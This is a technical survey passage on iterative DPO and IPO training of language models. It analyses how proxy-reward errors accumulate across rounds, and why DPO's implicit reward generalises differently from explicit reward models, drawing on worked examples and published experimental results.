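Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse the range between a fixed and a moving reference. Their reference is a weighted average, in log-probabilities, of the latest policy with weight $\alpha$ and the original model with weight $1-\alpha$. Let $L_t = \log(\pi_t/\pi_0)$ be the log-ratio of the policy after round $t$ to the original model, ignoring amounts that depend only on the prompt. With a frozen reward, this reference gives

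$$L_{t+1} = \alpha L_t + \frac{r}{\beta}, \qquad\text{which approaches}\qquad \frac{r}{\beta(1-\alpha)}$$

However many rounds follow, the policy moves no further than it would in $1/(1-\alpha)$ rounds with a moving reference. This limit is ten rounds for $\alpha = 0.9$ and twenty for $\alpha = 0.95$, so even a small weight on the original model stops the sum from growing without limit.

Chen and colleagues' own results concern IPO, in which an answer's reward is its chance of beating another sampled answer. They proved that with $\alpha = 1$ and consistently ordered preferences, the policy eventually puts all its probability on the top-ranked answer. This happens even when the preferences contain no errors, so losing variety over rounds doesn't by itself show that the reward is bad. They also simulated the update equations, without training a language model, on 4,924 ordered sets of preferences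 derived from human ratings of four answers. A larger $\alpha$ or a weaker penalty made the final policies more concentrated.

### Shared and independent errors

How fast errors accumulate under a moving reference depends on whether the same ones recur. Split each reward into the true reward, an error $b$ that is the same in every round, and fresh noise $\varepsilon_t$ with mean zero and standard deviation $s$:

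$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = T\,r^* + T\,b + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t$$

The total shared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$. The noise terms partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only $s\sqrt{T}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise in one round. If $s$ is three times the shared error per round, the total shared error equals the standard deviation of the total noise after nine rounds.

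The true reward's contribution also grows in proportion to $T$, so independent noise shrinks relative to it, while a shared error keeps its relative size. More rounds make a shared error harmful by concentrating the policy on the answers with the highest totals. This concentration eventually helps if the answer with the highest true reward still has the highest total, but if the error puts another answer on top, continued training moves the policy to that answer.

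A frozen reward model repeats all its errors in every round. Retraining it on new labels can make part of the error independent from one round to the next, but a bias that the labellers always have, such as a preference for long answers, will persist across rounds.

Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020) give a more optimistic result from reinforcement learning theory in *Leverage the Average*. They show that a KL penalty against the previous policy implicitly averages successive estimates of each action's value. In their performance bound, estimation errors average out instead of accumulating as they do in earlier bounds. They note that some of their assumptions fail for neural networks.

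According to *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021), such errors cancel if, for example, each one has an average of zero given everything that happened before. The paper also proposes a stronger penalty in iterations with large errors. In the sum rule, this means dividing each reward by its own $\beta_t$, so an unreliable reward counts for less.

Errors in successive rounds are unlikely to be independent. As *StaQ* (2025) points out, deep reinforcement learning often reuses the same network and overlapping data for successive estimates, so their errors are correlated. Errors are also correlated when developers retrain a reward model on all comparisons collected so far. If each round's error has standard deviation $s$ and the errors in any two rounds have a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of their sum after ten rounds is $5.3s$, compared with $3.2s$ for independent errors and $10s$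 for identical ones.

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran an experiment that helps separate the two kinds of error. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with DPO for three rounds, using the latest policy as the reference. After each round, a fixed 13-billion-parameter reward model labelled the policy's new answers, and Fu and Xue flipped a random share of the labels. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which an automatic judge preferred the policy to the model before DPO.

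| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

When half the labels were flipped, the data contained only noise, and the policy's quality barely changed. When 70% were flipped, most labels were wrong in every round, which amounts to an error shared across rounds, and the policy got steadily worse. Both results fit the sum rule.

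The results for 10% and 30% fit the rule less well. Most labels were still right, so the rule predicts slower progress, but the win rate fell in the third round. Fu and Xue attribute the decline to accumulated noise. However, independent noise would not lower the win rate on average if the round were solved exactly, so the cause is probably something the derivation leaves out.

They also tried a reference model that merges the weights of the policies from different rounds. With 10% of labels flipped, this raised the third-round win rate from 59.7% to 68.4%. With 70% flipped, the win rate was still only 46.4%, so the steadier reference reduced the effect of mostly wrong labels but didn't remove it.

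### When the policy labels its own answers

Measured against the original model, a policy's implicit reward is $\beta L_t$. Suppose the next round trains on exactly this reward, with the latest policy as its reference. The sum rule adds $\beta L_t/\beta = L_t$ to the existing log-ratio, which doubles it. The result changes if the score or the reference changes:

| Score used as the reward | Reference in the next round | Log-ratio after the next round |
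|---|---|---|
| $\beta L_t$, relative to the original model | Latest policy | $2L_t$ |
| $\beta(L_t - L_{t-1})$, relative to the previous policy | Latest policy | $L_t + (L_t - L_{t-1})$ |
| $\beta L_t$, relative to the original model | Original model | $L_t$ |

When the reward is scored relative to the previous policy, each round repeats the last round's change, so the log-ratio grows by the same amount every round, as it does with a frozen reward. Restarting from the original model instead reproduces the current policy. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, by Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), traits planted in a model likewise tended to grow over rounds of DPO when training continued from the latest model, but mostly did not when each round restarted.

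None of these procedures adds information about which answers are good. The first outside reward sets the direction of $L$, and self-labelling only changes its size. Suppose the first of $T$ rounds uses an outside reward and the rest use the policy's own. If each self-labelled round doubles $L$, the $T$ rounds have the same effect as $2^{T-1}$ rounds with that outside reward frozen, so 10 rounds are equivalent to 512.

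Self-labelling can also start without any outside reward, for example by using the log-probability reward in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. In the exact solution, each round raises every answer's probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and then rescales the probabilities, which favours the answer that was already most likely.

The paper proves that the policy becomes confident in its most likely answer. With $n$ samples per round, the bound on the share of prompts where confidence stays low shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the effect of a starting model with low confidence fades exponentially over rounds. These results guarantee only confidence, but they also imply quality if the policy's most likely answer is usually a good one.

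### A worked example

The true reward can rise for several rounds and then fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. In a small example with $\beta = 1$, a single prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The proxy reward is correct for A and C but too high for B, which the original model rarely gives.

| Answer | Initial probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
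| B | 0.05 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

With a frozen proxy and a moving reference, the probabilities after $T$ rounds are proportional to $0.45\,e^{T}$, $0.05\,e^{1.2T}$ and $0.50$. The last column of the table below gives the proxy's ranking accuracy on pairs of different answers drawn from the current policy.

| Rounds | A | B | C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
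| 0 | 45.0% | 5.0% | 50.0% | 0.51 | 0.47 | 92% |
| 1 | 64.7% | 8.8% | 26.5% | 0.75 | 0.68 | 77% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 51% |
| 4 | 78.9% | 19.5% | 1.6% | 1.02 | 0.87 | 9% |
| 10 | 54.9% | 45.1% | 0.0% | 1.09 | 0.73 | under 1% |
| 16 | 26.8% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 1.15 | 0.56 | under 1% |
| 20 | 14.2% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 1.17 | 0.48 | under 1% |

In the early rounds, most of the change comes from C becoming less likely, and the proxy correctly ranks C last. By round 4, C has almost disappeared, so later changes are mainly between A and B, which the proxy ranks in the wrong order. B becomes more likely than A in round 11, and in the long run the mean true reward approaches 0.4, lower than before training.

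The proxy never changes, but its accuracy falls from 92% to almost zero because the policy stops producing the pairs that the proxy ranks correctly. The true reward still peaks in round 4, when accuracy is only 9%, because the few remaining comparisons with C involve a much larger difference in reward.

Keeping the original model as the reference would hold the mean true reward at 0.68 in every round, avoiding the decline but giving up the gains of rounds 2 to 4. A mixed reference with $\alpha = 0.75$ would settle at the equivalent of four rounds, close to the peak, while $\alpha = 0.95$ would settle at the equivalent of twenty. Choosing $\alpha$ well requires knowing roughly how wrong the proxy is.

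Self-labelling with doubling reaches the same policies as the frozen proxy in fewer rounds. If the proxy labels the first round and the policy labels the rest with $\beta L_t$, the mean true reward over five rounds is 0.68, 0.81, 0.87, 0.79 and 0.56. The fifth round gives the same policy as 16 rounds with the proxy. If the policy instead uses its log-probabilities as the reward from the start, it puts more and more probability on C, its most likely answer, and the mean true reward falls to 0.03 after five rounds.

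If developers discover the mistake after round 4 and correct B's score to 0.4, one more round from the latest policy raises the mean true reward to 0.92. This is lower than the 0.99 it would have reached with correct scores from the beginning, because the four earlier errors are still in the sum.

Each round with the wrong score adds 0.2 to B's log-odds against A, and each round with the right score subtracts 0.6, so one correct round cancels three wrong ones. After twenty wrong rounds, one correct round would bring the mean only to 0.54. Restarting from the original model with the correct scores would give 0.70 after one round. That is better than continuing after twenty wrong rounds, but not better than continuing after four.

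The rewards in this example are invented, and their sizes determine the round in which the decline begins, so the example doesn't show how many rounds a real model can go through before it declines.

### Hard labels

The sum rule assumes that training uses the size of the reward, but in iterative DPO the labeller usually just picks a winner and a loser. In the example, the proxy scores B only 0.2 points higher than A, so under the Bradley-Terry model B should win 55% of their comparisons, but a labeller that always picks the higher score makes B win every time.

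If the same response in a pair always wins, the DPO loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the winner's lead in implicit reward grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 5 means training has multiplied the odds of the winner against the loser by $e^{50}$. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) summarises Azar and colleagues' argument that DPO overfits the data and effectively ignores the KL penalty when preferences are deterministic or nearly so. In practice, the learning rate and the number of training steps limit the lead, so the amount each round adds depends on these settings as well as on the reward.

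Azar and colleagues proposed IPO as a remedy. Its loss pushes the gap in log-ratio between the preferred and rejected responses towards a fixed target, $1/(2\beta)$, and rises again if the gap exceeds that target. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

However, a bounded lead doesn't restore the lost information about size. In the worked example, suppose the proxy is used to choose winners among answers from the latest policy, and IPO solves each round exactly. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the first round raises B relative to A by 0.25 and A relative to C by 0.475. The mistaken preference is then more than half as large as the correct one, compared with a fifth as large in the proxy's scores. As a result, B overtakes A in round 6 instead of round 11.

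Hard labels also limit the effect of large reward errors, because they record only which answer scored higher. An answer that the proxy overrates by a hundred points wins the same comparisons as one it overrates just enough to come first. Since $2L$ ranks answers in the same order as $L$, doubling a policy's implicit reward doesn't change the labels it produces. Iterative DPO with hard self-labels therefore doesn't necessarily show the exponential growth in the derivation, although repeating the same labels can still push the policy further every round.

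When preferences are cyclic, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward can reproduce them all. Chen and colleagues proved that iterative IPO can then oscillate instead of settling, given a fully moving reference and some sampling from the latest policy. In their simulations, which included 118 cyclic sets of preferences, a larger $\alpha$ and a weaker penalty each increased the average oscillation. They built the cyclic sets by scoring different pairs on different qualities, so these sets don't show how often people's overall preferences are cyclic.

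### Answers that nobody samples

The derivation also assumes that the labeller scores every answer, but a real round includes only a few samples per prompt. If the policy in the example writes four answers, B is among them only 19% of the time at the start, 58% after four exact rounds and 91% after ten. With small samples, an overrated answer can therefore go unscored in early rounds and be scored repeatedly later, when it has become common.

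DPO barely constrains answers outside its preference pairs. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that this holds even when the implicit reward is nearly right on every answer the reference model can give. If the implicit reward is 0.1 too low on all of these answers and $\beta = 0.1$, each gets only $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of its correct probability, and the remaining 63% of the total probability goes to answers the reference model never gives.

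A real language model gives almost every answer some probability, but it matters how small that probability can be. For DPO, Song and colleagues' performance guarantee depends on the largest ratio between the probability that *any* policy gives an answer and the probability that the reference model gives it. For reinforcement learning on an explicit reward model, only policies near the reference model matter. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the best policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R/\beta$. By the sum rule, this limit becomes $2RT/\beta$ after $T$ rounds with a moving reference, so the set of answers on which the reward model must be accurate can grow with each round.

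Their analysis does not cover loops that label fresh samples. If one round of such a loop accidentally makes an answer more likely, that answer can appear in the next round's samples, and a good labeller can then reject it.

Xiong and colleagues analyse this case for comparisons that follow the true reward. Their algorithm keeps the original model as the reference and refits the reward in every round to all the comparisons so far. Each new estimate replaces the last, so old errors don't add up. Xiong and colleagues also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and answer. The estimated reward can then be highly uncertain about new comparisons only a limited number of times, roughly in proportion to $d$, because each such comparison narrows down the weights.

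If one of the two answers in each pair always comes from the original model, their guarantee requires an initial dataset that already covers the difference between that model and the best policy. If the algorithm instead chooses the second answer's policy to make the comparison as informative as possible, it needs no such dataset. The number of comparisons it needs to get within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable objective then grows roughly as $d^2/\epsilon^2$. At least one round is guaranteed to produce a policy this close to the best, but it may not be the last round, so the algorithm uses a validation set to choose among the policies from all rounds.

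## Why the implicit reward of a DPO model generalises differently from a separate reward model

An explicit reward model and a DPO model can start from the same network and learn from the same preference pairs with the same loss. They then differ only in how they compute the reward. The network represents a prompt $x$ and answer $y$ as a list of numbers, the *hidden representation* $h_{x,y}$, and the explicit reward model takes a weighted sum of these numbers, $r = \langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle$. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer, DPO takes the log of the ratio between the token's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The implicit reward is the sum of these log-ratios multiplied by $\beta$.

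A DPO model's implicit reward and a separate reward model can express the same rewards, so if they score unfamiliar answers differently, it must be because training led them to different rewards. This difference matters even when an outside labeller ranks the answers in every round, because the implicit reward still extends those rankings to answers the labeller didn't rank.

### The gap on unfamiliar data

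Lin and colleagues made the first systematic comparison. They started from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, and trained both kinds of reward on one of three public collections at a time: UltraFeedback (labelled by GPT-4), conversations from Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare two chatbots), or Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own training collection, on the other two collections, and on three more: Nectar (chat answers ranked by GPT-4), WebGPT (answers to questions, ranked by people) and human-ranked summaries. The unfamiliar collections differ from the training data in their prompts, answers and labellers all at once.

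| Model | Training data | Familiar data: implicit | Familiar data: explicit | Unfamiliar data: implicit | Unfamiliar data: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 2B | Anthropic | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma 7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 7B | Anthropic | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
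| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Anthropic | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

The numbers are ranking accuracies in per cent, averaged over three training runs. On familiar data the two rewards were about equally accurate, with the explicit reward more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On unfamiliar data it was more accurate in over 90%. The mean gap was 3 percentage points and the largest was 7.

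Averaged over the nine rows, the explicit reward falls by about 10 points on unfamiliar data and the implicit one by about 13. The 3-point gap is small compared with either fall, part of which probably reflects harder test pairs.

Choosing a reward by its held-out accuracy on familiar data can also mean choosing the one that generalises worse. With Gemma 7B and Anthropic's data, the implicit reward was 3.6 points more accurate than the separate reward model on familiar pairs but 2 points less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

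A second experiment, with Gemma 2B only, tested the response shift (new answers to UltraFeedback's prompts) and the prompt shift (news articles instead of Reddit posts) separately. The explicit reward was more accurate under both shifts, and it was also the better labeller in a short run of iterative DPO.

Lin and colleagues trained the explicit reward for one pass over the data and DPO for two, because those settings gave the best accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. This difference weakens the comparison, since the extra pass might have made the implicit reward overfit its training data.

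### Judging an answer without being able to write it

*RLHF Workflow* had suggested a reason to expect such a gap. DPO changes how likely a model is to write an answer, and writing a good answer is often harder than recognising one. If the implicit reward depends on learning to write good answers, it should do worse than an explicit reward that depends only on recognising them.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that this reasoning fails, because the implicit reward depends only on relative changes in probability. Suppose the reference model gives all the correct answers to a problem a combined probability of $10^{-20}$, and a policy doubles the probability of each correct answer while very slightly lowering the probability of each incorrect one. Every correct answer then has an implicit reward of $\beta\log 2$ and every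 incorrect answer has a reward just below zero, so the implicit reward ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. But the policy would still need about $5\times10^{19}$ attempts to write a correct answer. In general, an implicit reward can rank all correct answers above all incorrect ones by a margin of $\delta$ without raising the chance of a correct answer by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

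Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists believe that finding one is hard in general. The team trained both kinds of reward from Pythia 1B on 1,000 random networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the pairs correctly and the explicit reward 98.0%. The DPO-trained model then tried once to write a route for each network, including the training networks, and never produced a valid one.

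An implicit reward can therefore be accurate even when its policy cannot write any correct answers. The experiment measured only ranking accuracy, so a difference in difficulty between writing and checking answers could still explain why DPO sometimes produces a worse policy than reinforcement learning against an explicit reward.

Razin and colleagues also tested two smaller differences. An explicit reward uses only the representation of the finished answer, while an implicit reward also depends on the representations of unfinished answers, which might be misleading. To remove this difference, they trained an explicit reward on the average of the representations at every token. Only the implicit reward subtracts the reference model's log-probability, so they also trained an implicit reward without a reference model. The generalisation gap remained in both tests, which used Llama 3.1 8B and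 UltraFeedback.

### How one training pair changes the scores of other answers

Their own explanation starts from a single training step. Suppose the step uses a prompt $x$ with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$. How does it change the score of a new answer $\bar y$ to another prompt $\bar x$? They assume that the hidden representations stay fixed, so that training changes only the final layer. For an explicit reward, the change is

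$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g$ is the probability, under the current reward, that the loser is the better answer. The new answer's score rises if its representation is more similar to the winner's than to the loser's. Its wording affects the score only through the representation. Language models tend to give similar representations to texts with similar meanings, so training on an answer that contains "yes" can also raise the score of one that contains "certainly".

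For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, with one token from the new answer and one from a training answer. Each pair contributes the similarity of the two representations just before the tokens, multiplied by a coefficient $\rho$. Contributions from the winner count positively and those from the loser negatively. For a token $a$ in the new answer and a token $b$ in the training answer,

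$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] \;-\; p_b(a) \;-\; p_a(b) \;+\; \sum_v p_a(v)\,p_b(v)$$

The first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. $p_a$ gives the model's next-token probabilities at the position of $a$, and $p_b$ does the same for $b$. The sum in the last term runs over the whole vocabulary.

The coefficient is positive when the tokens match, but it can be negative when they differ. Suppose that at both places the model gives "yes" and "certainly" a probability of 45% each and a third word 10%. The winner contains "yes". For a new answer that also has "yes" at that place, $\rho$ is about 0.52. For a new answer with "certainly", it is about −0.49. The update therefore lowers the score of "certainly" almost as much as it raises the score of "yes". Because next-token probabilities add up to one, making a token more likely mostly reduces the probability of the most likely alternatives,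 which are often its synonyms.

Razin and colleagues proved this for tokens that never occur in the training answers, assuming that the representations are fixed, every answer is a single token, both kinds of reward can fit the training data perfectly, and the learning rate is small enough. Under these conditions, both rewards end up ranking all training pairs correctly, but the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50% throughout training, no matter how good the representations are.

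The log-probability of a token $v$ after the prompt $x$ is $\langle U_v, h_x\rangle$ minus a term that is the same for every token, where $U_v$ is the token's row of weights in the final layer. The shared term cancels when the DPO loss compares the winner with the loser, so a training pair changes only the weights of its own two tokens. The weights of unseen tokens never change, so any two unseen tokens keep the difference in log-probability they had under the reference model. Their implicit rewards are therefore equal, which counts as a random guess between them.

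The explicit reward uses the same weights, $u$, for all answers. As training continues, the direction of $u$ approaches that of the separator with the widest margin between the winners' and losers' representations. The theorem guarantees that the explicit reward eventually ranks correctly every new pair that this separator ranks correctly. If the representations are arranged badly, the separator may rank very few new pairs correctly.

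Ordinary training updates every layer, and real answers contain hundreds of tokens, most of them common words that also appear in the training data. The theorem therefore identifies a cause of poor generalisation but doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

### Paraphrases and translations

The effect was most extreme in a controlled test by Razin and colleagues, who took 80 prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four short preferred answers that agreed, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected ones that disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". After training, the explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these answers perfectly, including on 40 new prompts. The researchers then reworded the answers, so that agreement became "certainly" or "absolutely" and disagreement became "not really" or "nope". The explicit reward still ranked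 every pair correctly, but the implicit reward's accuracy fell to about 2%, averaged over four models.

With an accuracy of 2%, the implicit reward scored the disagreeing answer higher almost every time, whereas the theorem predicts accuracy at chance level. A likely reason is that in the theorem the winner and loser follow the same text, so their effects on unseen tokens cancel, but in this test the two answers began with different phrases. Making "yes" more likely after "the answer is" takes probability from "certainly" in similar places, and making "no" less likely after "My judgement:" frees probability for "nope". The test was also unusually harsh, with only eight different answers and fifty passes over the data.

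For a more realistic test, they trained both rewards from six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of rewards on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a collection of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. They used GPT-4.1 to reword UltraFeedback's test answers with as little overlap as possible and to translate them into French and Spanish. The other tests came from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Unlike in Lin and colleagues' comparison, both rewards trained for the same number of passes. They also reached nearly the same training loss.

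| Trained on | Tested on | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, held out | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| UltraFeedback | the same, reworded | 57.9 | 68.7 |
| UltraFeedback | the same, in French | 61.6 | 64.5 |
| UltraFeedback | the same, in Spanish | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.3 | 59.4 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench maths | 73.7 | 51.3 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 83.0 | 75.4 |
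| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, held out | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | 51.5 | 98.8 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback, held out | 47.5 | 48.7 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback, reworded | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 74.0 | 60.4 |

The explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit one on reworded and translated answers, as the theory predicts. But rewording lowered the accuracy of both by about 7 points, and translation lowered the explicit reward's accuracy more. The implicit reward was already 11 points less accurate on ordinary held-out answers. Razin and colleagues suggest that these answers are themselves a mild case of rewording, because they resemble the training answers in meaning but use other words.

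The maths results are clearer evidence. Both rewards reached 97% on held-out RewardMATH pairs, but on RewardBench's maths pairs, which have similar content in a different form, the explicit reward scored 98.8% and the implicit reward did little better than chance.

The 11-point gap on held-out UltraFeedback pairs seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, who found the two rewards about equally accurate on familiar data. The amount of training data may explain the difference. Lin and colleagues trained on full collections, the smallest of which contains about 22,000 comparisons. A larger collection covers more ways of saying the same thing, so fewer words in the test are new to a reward that depends on wording. Even so, their explicit reward was 2.6 to 2.7 points more accurate than the implicit one on familiar UltraFeedback pairs with both Gemma models.

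Razin and colleagues got similar results with an explicit reward model that was asked whether an answer was good, using the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This reward scored 66.7% on reworded answers after UltraFeedback training and 91.8% on RewardBench's maths pairs after RewardMATH training. The advantage on reworded answers is therefore not limited to rewards computed as a weighted sum.

### New domains

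The implicit reward did better than the explicit reward when the subject changed. After training on UltraFeedback's chat data, it averaged 72.0% on the three maths and code tests, against 62.1% for the explicit reward. It won by more than a point in 78% of the comparisons on RewardBench's maths pairs and 72% of those on its code pairs, and the explicit reward never won on code. The reward based on prompting for a "Yes" did no better than the ordinary explicit reward, scoring 49.7% on RewardBench's maths pairs.

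This lead is as large as the implicit reward's deficit on familiar chat data, so implicit rewards do not always generalise worse. The reason for the lead is less clear. The implicit reward's accuracy on RewardBench's maths pairs was 73.7% after training on chat but only 51.5% after training on maths. If the higher accuracy came from detecting correct reasoning, training on correct and incorrect solutions should have helped. A more plausible explanation is that the model learned some feature of wording from the chat data that happens to distinguish good from bad answers in that test, but Razin and colleagues did not establish the cause.

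The implicit reward's lead also depends on the test set. After chat training, the two rewards tied on RewardMATH. After maths training, neither beat chance on chat answers, and the implicit reward led clearly only on code. All its clear wins were on the maths and code parts of RewardBench, with 200 pairs in each test.

Lin and colleagues had found similar exceptions with Gemma 2B. After training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward was about a point better than the explicit reward on UltraFeedback and Nectar, and it scored 73.6% to the explicit reward's 62.0% on RewardBench's reasoning section, which covers maths and code. After training on the full UltraFeedback collection, however, the explicit reward scored higher on that section, by 83.0% to 71.7%. This is the opposite of what Razin and colleagues found with 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The two studies also used different models and training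 settings, so the amount of data may not be the reason, but DPO's implicit reward clearly doesn't always have an advantage in new domains.

In repeated training, the kind of distribution shift matters more than its size. When a new round uses the same prompts, the responses mostly have similar content in different words, and the evidence for that kind of shift favours explicit rewards. The evidence doesn't reliably favour either explicit or implicit rewards when a round introduces a new subject.

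### DPO on answers that another model wrote

Wording matters for the policy as well as for its use as a labeller. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, studied what happens when DPO trains on answers that the policy would be unlikely to write. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the policy's probabilities for the winner and the loser. The sensitivities of the DPO loss to these two probabilities have the ratio

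$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_l}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}$$

Once the rejected answer is a thousand times less likely than the preferred one, the DPO loss is a thousand times more sensitive to the rejected answer's probability than to the preferred answer's. Researchers have argued that DPO then mainly lowers the probability of rejected answers and does little to raise that of preferred ones. The two answers share many words, so the preferred answer's probability often falls too, and the lost probability goes to answers outside the data. In a small artificial model with four prompts and ten possible answers, the probability of the preferred answers first rose and then fell, while that of the unseen answers grew.

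A loser that starts out unlikely reaches this stage sooner. If this is right, DPO should work best on pairs that the policy wrote itself. Yan and colleagues tested this on maths problems with two Baichuan models. The winners were either model-written answers or the dataset's own solutions, and the losers came from either the Baichuan model or an older Qwen model. GPT-4 marked the answers. The table gives the percentage that got full marks, averaged over two maths tests.

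| Source of winners | Source of losers | Baichuan2 13B | Baichuan2 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Baichuan model | Baichuan model | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Dataset | Baichuan model | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Baichuan model | Qwen model | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Dataset | Qwen model | 26.8 | 46.6 |

The 13B and 33B Baichuan models both did best when trained on pairs of answers from the 33B model. Yan and colleagues reused these answers for the 13B model because it wrote too few good ones itself and they considered the two models' outputs similar enough. The advantage was large for the 13B model, which got worse when the rejected answers came from Qwen, but some of its gain may have come from imitating a stronger model. For the 33B model, which trained on its own answers, the advantage over pairs written entirely by other models was less than a point.

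The results still give some support to generating new pairs in every round. Training on the policy's own answers also suits a reward that depends on wording, since the pairs then contain the words the policy uses.

Yan and colleagues also trained an explicit reward model and a DPO model from Baichuan2 33B on the same general preference data. The explicit reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from Anthropic's data rose steadily, while the DPO model's fluctuated and improved much more slowly in a second pass over the training data. A DPO model's quality as a labeller may therefore depend more on when training stops than an explicit reward model's does.

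They attribute this to a better-balanced loss, since an explicit reward model's loss is equally sensitive to the scores of the winning and losing answers. But DPO's loss is equally sensitive to the two implicit rewards, because the loss function is the same. DPO's loss is unbalanced only in its sensitivity to the probabilities of whole answers, and their appendix finds gradients of similar size at the level of single tokens. The accuracy curves are therefore better evidence of instability than the argument about balance.

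### Evidence from 2026

The gap also appears in more recent public models. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a reward can match an answer's style to the user's request. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers with similar content that differ in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail. For each answer, a language model wrote a request that this answer fits better than the other three. For example, one request is for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another is for an explanation a teenager would follow.

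One comparison used the explicit reward model and the DPO model from the Tulu 3 family, both built on Llama 3.1 8B. The explicit reward ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, and the DPO model's implicit reward 55.4%. The explicit reward was ahead in all four areas tested, by 5 to 9 points. It picked the best of four answers 39.3% of the time, against 31.1% for the implicit reward and 25% for random guessing. It also gave the same ranking more often when the request was reworded.

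These results match the earlier pattern on a harder task, but they are not a controlled replication, because Zhou and Li evaluated existing public models rather than training a matched pair. Language models wrote all the requests and answers, and the benchmark measures stylistic fit, so the results provide little evidence of whether either reward can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

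Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, compared the two kinds of reward on maths, where they could check the final answers. They trained the rewards on correct and incorrect solutions written by the policy. They first tested them with best-of-n sampling from the same policy, so the answers had the same format as the training data. They then tested them on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first mistake in a solution and the solutions have a different format from the training data.

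Gao, Chen and colleagues also trained a third reward, which uses the same log-ratio as DPO, averaged over the tokens written so far. Training raises this average at every point in a solution if the final answer is correct and lowers it if the answer is wrong. In the table, the explicit reward is a model called Q-RM, and higher numbers are better.

| Starting model | Best-of-n: DPO | Best-of-n: explicit | Finding mistakes: DPO | Finding mistakes: explicit | Finding mistakes: retrained log-ratio |
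|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 26.3 | 27.1 | 27.8 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.7 | 47.3 | 42.4 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 | 8.3 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.9 | 19.7 | 31.9 | 37.7 | 38.3 |

The DPO reward was within a point of the explicit reward on the familiar format, but on the unfamiliar format it was clearly behind with three of the four models and level with the fourth. However, ProcessBench also differs in requiring a score for each step. The DPO loss constrains only the total for a whole answer, so many ways of dividing that total among the steps fit the training data equally well.

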